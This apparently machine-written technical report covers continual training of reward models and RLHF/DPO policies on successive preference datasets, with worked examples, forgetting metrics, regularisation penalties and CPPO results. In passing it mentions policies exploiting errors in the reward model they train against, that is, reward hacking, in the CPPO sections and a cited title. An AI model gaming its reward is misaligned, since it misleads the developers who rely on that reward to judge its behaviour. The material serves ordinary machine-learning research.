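# Continual training of language-model reward models on successive preference datasets

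## Reward models and the ways to update them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. People, or another AI model, first compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. Developers then train a chat model to produce answers that score highly. They use the reward model in place of human judges because no team of annotators could grade every answer produced during training. New comparisons keep coming in after the reward model is finished. Some concern answers or tasks absent from the first batch, and some contradict it, so the developer has to decide whether to train a new reward model, adjust the old one or leave it alone.

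### From comparisons to a trained model

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two answers, of which a judge marked one, y_w, as better than the other, y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual route from such pairs to scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a judgment depend on the difference between two scores:

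$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average of −ln p over all the pairs, where p is the predicted probability of the judge's choice. If the chosen answer scores 3 and the other scores 2, the margin is 1, p is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other answer, p would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair changes the margin. Its size is 1 − p, which is 0.27 when the judge chooses the higher-scoring answer and 0.73 when the judge chooses the lower-scoring one. A new comparison that contradicts earlier ones therefore has the strongest effect on models that learned the earlier ones well.

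Scores of 103 and 102 fit the same judgment as well as 3 and 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes from this that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, and that scores away from the labelled data are extrapolations that the data do not determine.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to maximise

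$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, scored 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. A policy that always gives the better answer gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65. The best policy gives that answer with probability 0.88 and totals 0.72. In general, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model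 is accurate and preserves some variety in the policy's answers.

Their own contribution was to turn that optimum around. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) accordingly does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with the loss

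$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

With the numbers above, a policy with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 has a margin of 0.5 × (ln 1.76 − ln 0.24) = 1, which equals the score difference that produced the policy. Its loss is again 0.31. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69. When updates come in stages, a developer who makes the latest policy the new reference therefore resets every margin to 0, including those built up from earlier pairs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO on successive datasets, avoids this problem by measuring all stages against one fixed base model.

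### Why new pairs arrive

D1, D2 and so on denote the batches of preference pairs in order of arrival. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard problem, in which a single model must adapt to each dataset in turn with access only to that dataset. A developer who kept the old pairs has more options, and which of them is sensible depends on why D2 exists.

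Often the cause is the training itself. A policy that trains against a reward model drifts away from the answers in D1, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). The standard remedy is iterated RLHF, which repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model, and retrains the policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, explains that fresh pairs are gathered before each round because reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly on a new policy's output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important assumption of preference collection that the best data come from the current family of models, but admits that the need is not well documented. The same problem occurs in image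 generation, where *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model to the output of newer generators and restricts the direction of each weight update to protect accuracy on the old pairs. In all these cases, the labels in D1 remain correct for the answers they were given to.

New tasks are another cause. A team that trained for safety may later want helpfulness or faithfulness as well, which is an example Wu and colleagues give of what they call continual preference alignment. The old labels also remain valid in this case, but training on a new task can worsen performance on an old one even when the two don't contradict each other. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it found tension between the two. On Meta's helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model reached 63.2% accuracy and the safety model 56.2%.

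People sometimes come to judge the same answers differently. For example, annotators who used to favour the longer of two correct answers may now favour the shorter. The new label is then meant to replace the old one, which this report calls supersession. Only changed judgments call for supersession, not new answers or new tasks. Wu and colleagues put it under continual value alignment, which includes unlearning outdated notions, and found that nobody had yet explored editing or unlearning methods for it in preference learning.

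A developer could have old pairs relabeled to check whether annotators' standards have changed, but this is hard to detect because some labels will flip by chance. *Llama 2* reports that, on Meta's safety pairs, the safety reward model matched 94.3% of the labels where annotators had called one answer significantly better, but only 55.3% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Reversals among close pairs are therefore weak evidence that standards have changed.

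### Four ways to respond

Once D2 arrives, the developer can retrain on all the data, continue training the last model, train a new model on only the newest data, or leave the model unchanged. The table shows what each option requires at round k if every round adds N new pairs.

| Response | Pairs to process | Pairs to keep | If someone asks for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the base model on D1 to Dk | kN | all | remove the pair and retrain |
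| Continue from the last model on Dk | N | newest, plus any old sample for replay | the weights may still carry its influence |
| Restart from the base model on Dk alone | N | newest | an old pair has no direct effect after the next round |
| Leave the model as it is | none | none | the weights may still carry its influence |

Wolf and colleagues collect preferences on 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds and start every reward model from the same base. When each model trains on all the data so far, the training sets grow from 1,000 pairs to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. One pass over each set therefore covers 10,000 pairs in total, compared with 4,000 when each model trains only on the newest batch. The researchers also test a compromise that samples from all the batches and keeps the training set the same size each round.

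Storage, by contrast, costs almost nothing. Meta's collection of 1.4 million comparisons comes to roughly 6 gigabytes of text, at four bytes per token and about 1,030 tokens per comparison (800 for the dialogue and first answer, 230 for the second). Academic research has nonetheless mostly focused on limiting storage. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 conference papers and found that all but three limited the number of stored examples, while more than half never mentioned computing cost. Preference labels cost much more than the space to store them. Lambert puts a human judgment at a dollar or more in 2026, and an AI judgment at under a cent. Replacing a human-labelled collection of Meta's size would therefore cost at least 1.4 million dollars, which is a good reason to keep old pairs while their labels are still valid.

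Privacy can still determine which update method a developer chooses. Preference data may include real users' conversations, and full retraining requires the developer to keep them. Verwimp and colleagues cite the European right to be forgotten as a reason to want models from which particular data can be removed. Keeping all the data creates the greatest privacy risk but also allows the cleanest removal, because the developer can retrain without the data in question. Deleting the old pairs and continuing from the last model reduces that risk, but the weights may retain information from the deleted pairs. Even restarting on only the newest pairs may not remove the old data's influence completely, since the policy that wrote the new answers may have been trained against the old reward model.

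Continuing from the last model can save computation, but there is evidence that it can reduce accuracy even when all the data is available. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) compares a network trained from a random start on a full dataset with one trained first on half of it and then on the whole. Both fit the training data equally well, but the second did worse on test data. It is unclear how far this result applies to reward models, which start from a pretrained language model even when they are retrained. Lambert also describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice for reward models, whereas the networks in the comparison were trained until their training accuracy reached its maximum.

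Not updating the model is reasonable as long as the policy and the judgments stay the same. When judgments change, a model that isn't updated can do no better than chance. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for forgetting selectively when part of a user's preferences change, simulates a flip in half of the preferences. A model that never updated earned an average reward of 0.541, compared with 0.542 for random choice. A simple updating method reached 0.601 after ten passes over the interactions, and the proposed method reached 0.641. After one pass, the simple method was also at 0.541, so a very light update may not help.

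Full retraining can preserve outdated preferences when the datasets disagree. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* describes joint training on all the data as the best possible setup, which other methods try to match, but this assumes that the datasets agree. Suppose 300 judges in D1 preferred answer A to answer B, and 100 judges in D2 prefer B to A. The Bradley-Terry loss on the combined data is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the retrained model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred and scores it 1.1 points higher than B (the natural logarithm of 3). Because the old judgments outnumber the new ones, the developer has to remove, relabel or down-weight the old pairs for the model to prefer B.

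### Measuring what an update loses

Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier preferences after training on later ones. To measure it, a developer sets aside test pairs from every batch and tests the reward model on all of them after every training stage. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

| After training on | D1 test | D2 test | D3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
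| D2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| D3 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define backward transfer as the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after training on that task, averaged over the earlier tasks. For D1 this is 0.66 − 0.72 = −0.06, for D2 it is 0.68 − 0.70 = −0.02, and the average is −0.04. A positive value would mean that later training had helped. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measure forgetting as the best accuracy at any earlier stage minus the final accuracy. Accuracy on D1 was 0.75 after the second stage, so its forgetting is 0.09. Forgetting for D2 is 0.02, and the average is 0.055. The two measures differ because training on D2 raised accuracy on D1 from 0.72 to 0.75, and backward transfer leaves out that gain and its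 later loss.

How much a model forgets depends on how long it trains on the new data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network on twenty successive rotations of handwritten digits. Increasing the number of passes over each rotation from one to five moved backward transfer from −0.08 to −0.40 and average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43. The same network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 with five passes over shuffled data. Single-pass training might also limit forgetting in reward models, though preference pairs are very different from rotated digits.

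A model can avoid forgetting altogether by not changing, so a second measure is also needed. Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence as the newest-task accuracy of a model trained on all the data together, minus that of the sequentially trained model. If joint training reached 0.77 on D3, the intransigence in the table would be 0.03. There is a tension between stability and adaptation, because a stronger penalty on moving away from the earlier model lowers forgetting but raises intransigence.

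Some recent work suggested that reinforcement learning largely avoids forgetting. Wolfe reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning without replay (mixing old examples into the new training) caused far less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes this, arguing that older test datasets may already have been in the models' pretraining data, and finds severe forgetting on a newer benchmark. This debate concerns policies, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, so its training is closer to supervised fine-tuning.

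Accuracy can also hide a decline, because it shows only whether a margin has the right sign. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, the average harmlessness margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707 when DPO on helpfulness pairs followed DPO on harmlessness pairs. Accuracy on the earlier objective still stayed above the neutral baseline in both training orders, at 61.4% and 55.4%.

None of these measures separates forgetting from supersession. Suppose the D1 test in the table has 100 pairs, and people have since reversed their judgment on 20 of them. After the first stage, the model matches the old labels on 58 of the 80 unchanged pairs and 14 of the 20 reversed ones. After the third stage, it matches them on 60 unchanged pairs and 6 reversed ones. Its accuracy has fallen from 72% to 66% by the old labels but risen from 64% to 74% by the current ones.

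## What the mathematics predicts for preferences learned in sequence

In one round of RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). Applying the same rule over several rounds predicts what happens to an old preference when a later reward model is consistent with it, unrelated to it or opposed to it. The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which doesn't happen in real training.

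### From one round to several

Rafailov and colleagues write the optimal policy for a prompt x as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that nothing does better, solve this for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and put the result into the RLHF objective. The objective for that prompt becomes

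$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies match, so π* is the only optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A second round that uses the first round's policy as its reference is then a second update on top of the first, which is also the starting point of *COPR* (2024), a method for continual preference learning. Substituting each policy into the next gives, after k rounds,

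$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y) + \dots + r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With only two answers, A and B, it is easier to work with the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Each round adds the difference between their scores (A's minus B's), divided by β, to the log-odds.

Suppose β is 1 and the original policy gives A and B equal probability. The first reward model scores A two points above B, so the first round raises A's probability to 88%. Judges then change their minds, and the second reward model scores A three points below B. The log-odds of A over B are now 2 − 3 = −1, so A's probability falls to 27%. If the developer had trained the original policy on the second reward alone, it would be 5%.

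The sum doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so the latest judgment has no priority. If three rounds had each favoured A by 2 points, a later round at −3 would still leave A with a 95% probability of being preferred. Exact training therefore retains the old preference, which makes it difficult to remove.

Successive rounds often reward much the same thing. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that K rounds on one reward produce the same policy as a single round with the penalty weight reduced to β/K. For two answers that start equally likely and are scored 1 and 0, with β at 0.5, the better answer has a probability of 88% after one round, 98% after two and 99.75% after three. By then the other answer appears about once in 400 samples. If judges later come to prefer it, a policy that learns from its own samples will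 rarely produce it and so rarely receive the new reward. An answer with a probability of exactly 0 stays at 0 under any reward.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result for resetting the reference. If each round is solved accurately enough, then on most prompts every policy in the sequence produces the best answers at least half as often as the original policy did. This guarantee assumes that the reward stays fixed, so it doesn't cover an answer that becomes best only after the judges change their minds.

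Two procedures with the same optimum can also perform differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference each round with keeping the first reference and reducing the penalty weight to β/i in round i. The reduced penalty did better than a constant one but worse than the resets. The paper's proposed explanation is that resets keep the policy close to answers that the reward model scored reliably in the previous round.

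### Choosing the reference

A developer can also use a reference that blends the original and latest policies. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse a reference proportional to π_t^α π_0^(1−α). *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) derives a training loss from a similar blend. In log-odds, each new round multiplies everything learned earlier by α. When α is 0.5, a reward from five rounds ago has 1/32 of its original effect.

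In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead add the earlier reward again in the second round, with a weight that the developer chooses. They designed this for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where the earlier preference remains valid.

The table applies these choices to two norms (general preferences, such as favouring the shorter of two correct answers). In the first round, both norms favour A by 2 points. In the second, the new reward model reverses one norm by 3 points and scores the two options equally on the other. Each entry is A's final probability, with β = 1 and both options equally likely at the start.

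| Second round | Reversed norm (+2, then −3) | Untouched norm (+2, then 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy as reference | 27% | 88% |
| Original policy as reference | 5% | 50% |
| Equal blend of the two (α = 0.5) | 12% | 73% |
| Latest policy as reference, first reward added again at full weight | 73% | 98% |

The developer wants 5% in the first column and 88% in the second, but none of the four settings gives both. Each setting applies to all prompts alike, so any setting that removes the reversed norm also weakens the valid one. Getting both results requires identifying the prompts on which judgments have changed and treating them differently.

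The choice of reference also affects how quickly DPO learns from a reversed pair. Suppose a policy has learned a margin of 2 for A over B and then trains on a new pair in which B is preferred. The pair's initial gradient weight is 0.88 if DPO measures margins from the original policy and 0.5 if it measures them from the latest policy. With Lou and colleagues' loss and the first reward at full weight, it is 0.12. They present the lower weight as protection for the earlier preference. That protection is sensible when helpfulness training follows harmlessness training, but it slows the replacement of a norm that people have abandoned.

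Chen and colleagues show that a policy can keep changing even when preferences stay fixed. Judges may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the reference is always the latest policy and that policy also supplies the answers for comparison, the policy can keep cycling among the three. In simulations with 118 such circular preference tables, built from ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, the swings grew on average as the reference moved closer to the latest policy. A developer who saw only the policy's behaviour might wrongly conclude that people's norms were changing.

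### Pooling old and new labels

Retraining a reward model on all the data combines labels instead of rewards, which can give quite a different result. Suppose 80% of 30,000 old labels favour A over B, and 90% of 10,000 new labels favour B. A then has 24,000 + 1,000 = 25,000 of the 40,000 labels, or 62.5%. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels learns this share, which matches neither the old judges nor the new ones, and scores A 0.51 points above B. A model fitted to the new labels alone learns a 10% share for A and scores it 2.20 points below B.

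Policy training can turn a modest reward lead into near certainty. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1 and the starting policy produces A and B equally often, a reward gap of 0.51 points in A's favor leads the trained policy to produce A 99.4% of the time, even though nine in ten of the recent judges prefer B.

The developer would need more than 22,500 new labels at the same 90% before the pooled model preferred B. Weighting each old label at less than 4/9 of a new one would have the same effect. Reversing a norm by collecting more data in the usual way could therefore take several rounds, even though the judges had completely changed their minds before the first round.

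Training in sequence is less sensitive to the number of labels than pooling, because it adds one reward per round no matter how many labels produced it, whereas pooling weights each batch by its size. If a policy learns from the old labels and then the new ones, with β at 1 and the latest policy as reference, the log-odds of A are 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which gives A a probability of 31%. With only 500 new labels and the same 90% majority, the sequential result would still be 31%, though much noisier, while the pooled reward model would give A 79%.

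### Why scores from different reward models are not comparable

Each reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero level for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shift multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The sums above therefore remain valid, although raw scores from different models can't be safely compared.

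Suppose the old reward model scores answers A and B at 3 and 2 on one prompt and at 5 and 4 on another. The new model scores them at −1 and −2 on the first prompt and at 6 and 5 on the second. Both models prefer A to B on each prompt, yet A's average score has dropped from 4 to 2.5. A developer tracking average reward across updates would see a decline in quality that hadn't happened. One discarding answers that score below 0 would start rejecting A on the first prompt.

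Some developers shift the scores so that they average 0 over a set of answers to each prompt. The zero level then depends on those answers, so it changes when a newer policy supplies the answers. Judges can also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that this is valid in theory and sometimes improves label quality. Enough of these comparisons would give all prompts a common zero level within one reward model, but each model would still have its own arbitrary constant added to every score.

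Score gaps within a prompt are better defined, though their size depends on how consistent the judges were. If 95% of judges prefer A, the fitted gap is 2.94 points. If a less careful group holds the same norm but picks A only 75% of the time, the gap is 1.10. In sequential training, the first group's preference would count almost three times as much. The simplest way to compare two reward models is to measure their accuracy on the same test pairs, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

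### Why real training departs from the formulas

The formulas assume that training can adjust the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. In practice, D2 covers only some prompts. The second reward model still scores the prompts in D1, but no new labels constrain those scores. If its gap on an old prompt happened to be 0, A would stay at 88% in the example above, while a gap of −1.5 would lower A to 62%. The effects can extend well beyond chat preferences. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue significantly lowered scores on a commonsense test and two mathematics tests.

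Shared parameters are the reason that training on one prompt affects another. In a simple reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Let d be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. One gradient step on a new pair changes the margin on an old pair by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\; d_{\mathrm{old}} \cdot d_{\mathrm{new}}$$

where η is the learning rate and p is the predicted probability of the new label. Say the features are length and caution, and the old pairs favoured answers that were longer and more cautious, so d_old is (1, 1). New pairs on an unrelated topic favour shorter answers, so d_new is (−1, 0). The product is −1, and every step on the new topic weakens the old preference. A positive product would strengthen it, and 0 would leave it alone. For small steps in a deep network the same expression holds approximately, with the gradients of the margins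 in place of the features.

Incomplete training adds errors that accumulate over rounds. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee on the condition that each round's policy is within a certain KL divergence of the exact optimum, and the permitted divergence falls faster than the inverse square of the number of rounds. For ten rounds starting from an even choice between two answers, it is about 0.00002. This condition is sufficient, so training may still work with larger errors. Keeping the original reference is also risky. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of at least 1/6, and basic policy-gradient training nearly eliminates it before it eventually recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout.

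Another problem with DPO is that its margins may have no finite optimum. If all the labels favour A over B, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the optimal policy never produces B. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this holds for any penalty weight. Labels can also be unanimous by chance when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

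The outcome of sequential DPO then depends on when each stage stops. If the first stage stops with log-odds of 1 for A, a second-stage change of −3 lowers the probability of A to 12%. If the first stage stops at 10, the same change leaves it at 99.9%. *COPR* argues that replay makes this worse, because repeated training on old pairs widens their margins further. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a separate reward model gives some protection because in practice it underfits, which keeps the reward gaps finite. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), trains each margin towards a finite target.

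### Four penalties for limiting forgetting

Researchers on continual learning have developed several penalties that discourage a network from moving away from its earlier state. Three of them add the same kind of term to the loss on new data:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \Omega_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\mathrm{old}})^2$$

Here θ_i is one of the network's parameters, θ_i^old is its value after the previous stage, Ω_i is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

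An L2 penalty sets every Ω_i to 1, so all parameters are equally hard to move. In the example with 80% old and 10% new support for A, suppose a single parameter sets the margin between A and B. Training on the new labels brings A to 10% without a penalty, 32% with λ at 0.1, and 69% with λ at 1. If a different norm had its own parameter, the new pairs would not change that parameter even without a penalty. The penalty therefore helps preserve a valid norm only to the extent that the norm shares parameters with the new data. It always resists replacing a norm that the new labels reverse.

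Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes a parameter harder to move if the old model's predictions depend on it. Its Ω_i is the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of a label. For a Bradley-Terry reward model with margin m this works out to

$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

EWC calculates a parameter's importance as an average over old pairs, with each pair weighted by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95% confident, so a firmly learned preference gets less protection than a doubtful one. This is partly reasonable, because a large margin can shrink a good deal before the predictions change much. But EWC calculates the importance only once, at the old parameter values, and doesn't increase it as the margin shrinks. The calculation also doesn't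 account for whether people still agree with the old labels.

Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures how sensitive the network's output is to each parameter, and needs no labels. The importance is the average size of the slope of the squared output, which for a reward model is

$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,2\,|r|\,\left|\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\,\right]$$

Applying MAS to raw reward scores is a problem because the importances depend on the arbitrary zero level of r. Adding 100 to scores of 3 and 2 changes no preference but makes the importances at least 34 times as large. Applying MAS to the margins between scores would avoid this, but it would still protect whatever the old model was sensitive to, including norms that people have since dropped.

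Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the network's outputs and leaves its parameters free. Before training on D2, the developer records the old model's predictions on the new pairs. Training then rewards agreement with both the new labels and those predictions. If a share s of the new labels favours A, the old model predicts q, and λ is the weight on the old predictions, the best compromise is

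$$p = \frac{s + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}$$

With s at 0.10, q at 0.80 and λ at 1, A gets 45%. With λ at 3, it gets 62.5%, which matches the pooled result because the old predictions have the same effect as 30,000 extra labels. LwF therefore brings back the problem with pooling even when the developer has deleted all the old data. It also resists change most where the new labels contradict the old model, which is where a reversed norm would show up.

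None of the four methods distinguishes norms to keep from norms to replace, because none uses information about which old judgments still hold. A developer who has that information can apply it to three of them, by calculating importance in EWC and MAS only from old pairs that remain valid, and by leaving new pairs on which a norm has reversed out of LwF's distillation loss. A uniform L2 penalty has no such setting. Even with the right pairs selected, EWC and MAS will slow the replacement of a reversed norm if a valid one depends on the same parameters.

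## Continual reinforcement learning with CPPO

All four penalties use a single number, λ, to set how strongly training holds a model to its earlier state. Continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO) instead sets this strength separately for each answer, based on how likely the policy was to write it and how highly the reward model scored it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) designed this early method for developers who want to continue RLHF on new preferences but no longer have the old data.

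### The objective and the retention penalty

CPPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. The policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. A second network, the critic, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) what reward to expect. The advantage A_i measures how much better token i turned out than the critic predicted. PPO maximises

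$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i = \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x_i)}$$

where ρ_i compares the token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising it to 0.12 but gives nothing for going further. Each batch therefore moves the policy only a little, although many small moves can still add up to a large one.

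To limit the total change, CPPO adds a penalty on each token in the sampled answer:

$$L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(x_i) - \log \pi_{t-1}(x_i)\big)^2$$

Here π_{t−1} is the policy after the previous task. A token incurs a penalty of 0.48 if its probability either doubles or halves. Computing a KL divergence would require the old policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. For 512 summaries of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, those probabilities take up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The squared difference requires only the probabilities of the tokens in the summaries, which take up about 51 kilobytes.

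The full objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(x)\,L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_i - \beta(x)\,L^{\mathrm{KR}}_i - c\,L^{\mathrm{VF}}_i\big]$$

The last term trains the critic. The learning weight α controls how much the policy learns from answer x, and the retention weight β controls how strongly training keeps that answer's probability close to its old value. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 for every answer gives ordinary PPO.

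### Five types of answer

Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that a policy should mainly learn from answers it is likely to give, and should preserve only the old behaviour that earns high rewards. They sort each batch by two quantities, the answer's probability P and its reward R, measured from the batch average:

$$u = \frac{P - \mu_P}{k\,\sigma_P}, \qquad v = \frac{R - \mu_R}{k\,\sigma_R}$$

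where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch and k is 0.85. An answer is normal, with both weights equal to 1, if u or v lies between −1 and 1. The other answers fall into four types. The table works through one example of each, with a probability 1.02 standard deviations from the mean (u = ±1.2) and a reward 1.36 standard deviations from it (v = ±1.6). The weights have a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 2.5.

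| Type | u | v | Learning weight α | Retention weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | 1.2 | 1.6 | u = 1.2 | v = 1.6 |
| Overfitting | 1.2 | −1.6 | u = 1.2 | 2 + v = 0.4, raised to 0.5 |
| High-variance | −1.2 | 1.6 | v = 1.6 | 2 + u = 0.8 |
| Noisy | −1.2 | −1.6 | 2 + u = 0.8 | 2 + v = 0.4, raised to 0.5 |

A high-performance answer already has a high probability and a high reward, so CPPO reinforces and preserves it. An overfitting answer has a high probability but a low reward, and a strong retention penalty would keep it likely. A high-variance answer has a high reward but a low probability, and a strong penalty would hold back the useful change of making it more likely. CPPO reduces both weights for noisy answers because learning from them may exploit errors in the reward model.

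The high-variance row above uses the published formula with u and v swapped, because the published order is probably a misprint. The original order would give this answer an α of −1.2 and a β of 3.6. Training would then push the policy away from a good answer, contrary to the constraints printed beside the formula.

Most answers probably get no special treatment, because about 84% of a batch would count as normal if probability and reward were independent and normally distributed.

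A second version of CPPO learns the weights. Before updating the policy, it uses gradient descent to choose an α and a β for each answer, or 1,024 weights for a batch of 512 answers. The loss penalises weights that move away from 1 but rewards the differences between answer types shown in the table, such as a higher α for overfitting answers than for normal ones. CPPO discards these weights before the next batch. For the smallest GPT-2 model, learning the weights took about 8 seconds per batch, compared with 400 seconds to generate the answers.

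### Forgetting in the reward model

The main experiment uses human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Task 1 has 52,243 training pairs from the forum r/relationships. Task 2 has 40,291 pairs from 28 other categories, including books, travel and cooking. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters on task 1 for five passes, then on task 2 for five passes without the task 1 pairs. They did this once with plain continued training and once with the memory aware synapses (MAS) penalty.

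| Reward model | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 74.4% | not reported |
| After task 2, plain training | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After task 2, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |

MAS cut forgetting from 4.7 points to 2.4 and barely reduced accuracy on the new task. Task 1 has 45,148 test pairs, so the sampling error of each accuracy is only about 0.2 points, too small to explain the difference. However, the results don't include any measure of how much accuracy varies between training runs. Forgetting may also be milder with the usual single pass over the data than with the five passes used in this experiment.

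Zhang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model after retraining on both tasks, which would show how much accuracy a developer loses by discarding the old pairs. The only model they report training on all the pairs has 6.7 billion parameters. It reached 76.2% on task 1 and 75.9% on task 2, but its size may account for some of its lead.

### Results for the policy

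Zhang and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 model as the policy and first fine-tuned it on human-written summaries from task 1. The larger reward model served as an independent judge, since a policy can learn to exploit the reward model it trains against. They also measured ROUGE, the word overlap with human-written summaries. In the table, forgetting is the drop in the judge's score on task 1 after training on task 2, so a negative value is an improvement.

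| Method | Judge's score, both tasks | ROUGE, both tasks | Forgetting on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain reward model | 2.502 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| PPO, MAS reward model | 2.612 | 0.188 | 0.080 |
| PPO with L2 penalty | 2.700 | 0.196 | 0.062 |
| PPO with MAS on the policy too | 2.714 | 0.179 | 0.039 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.801 | 0.196 | 0.040 |
| PPO with LwF | 2.824 | 0.179 | 0.030 |
| Retraining on both tasks with PPO | 2.666 | 0.200 | 0.061 |
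| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.099 | 0.179 | −0.164 |
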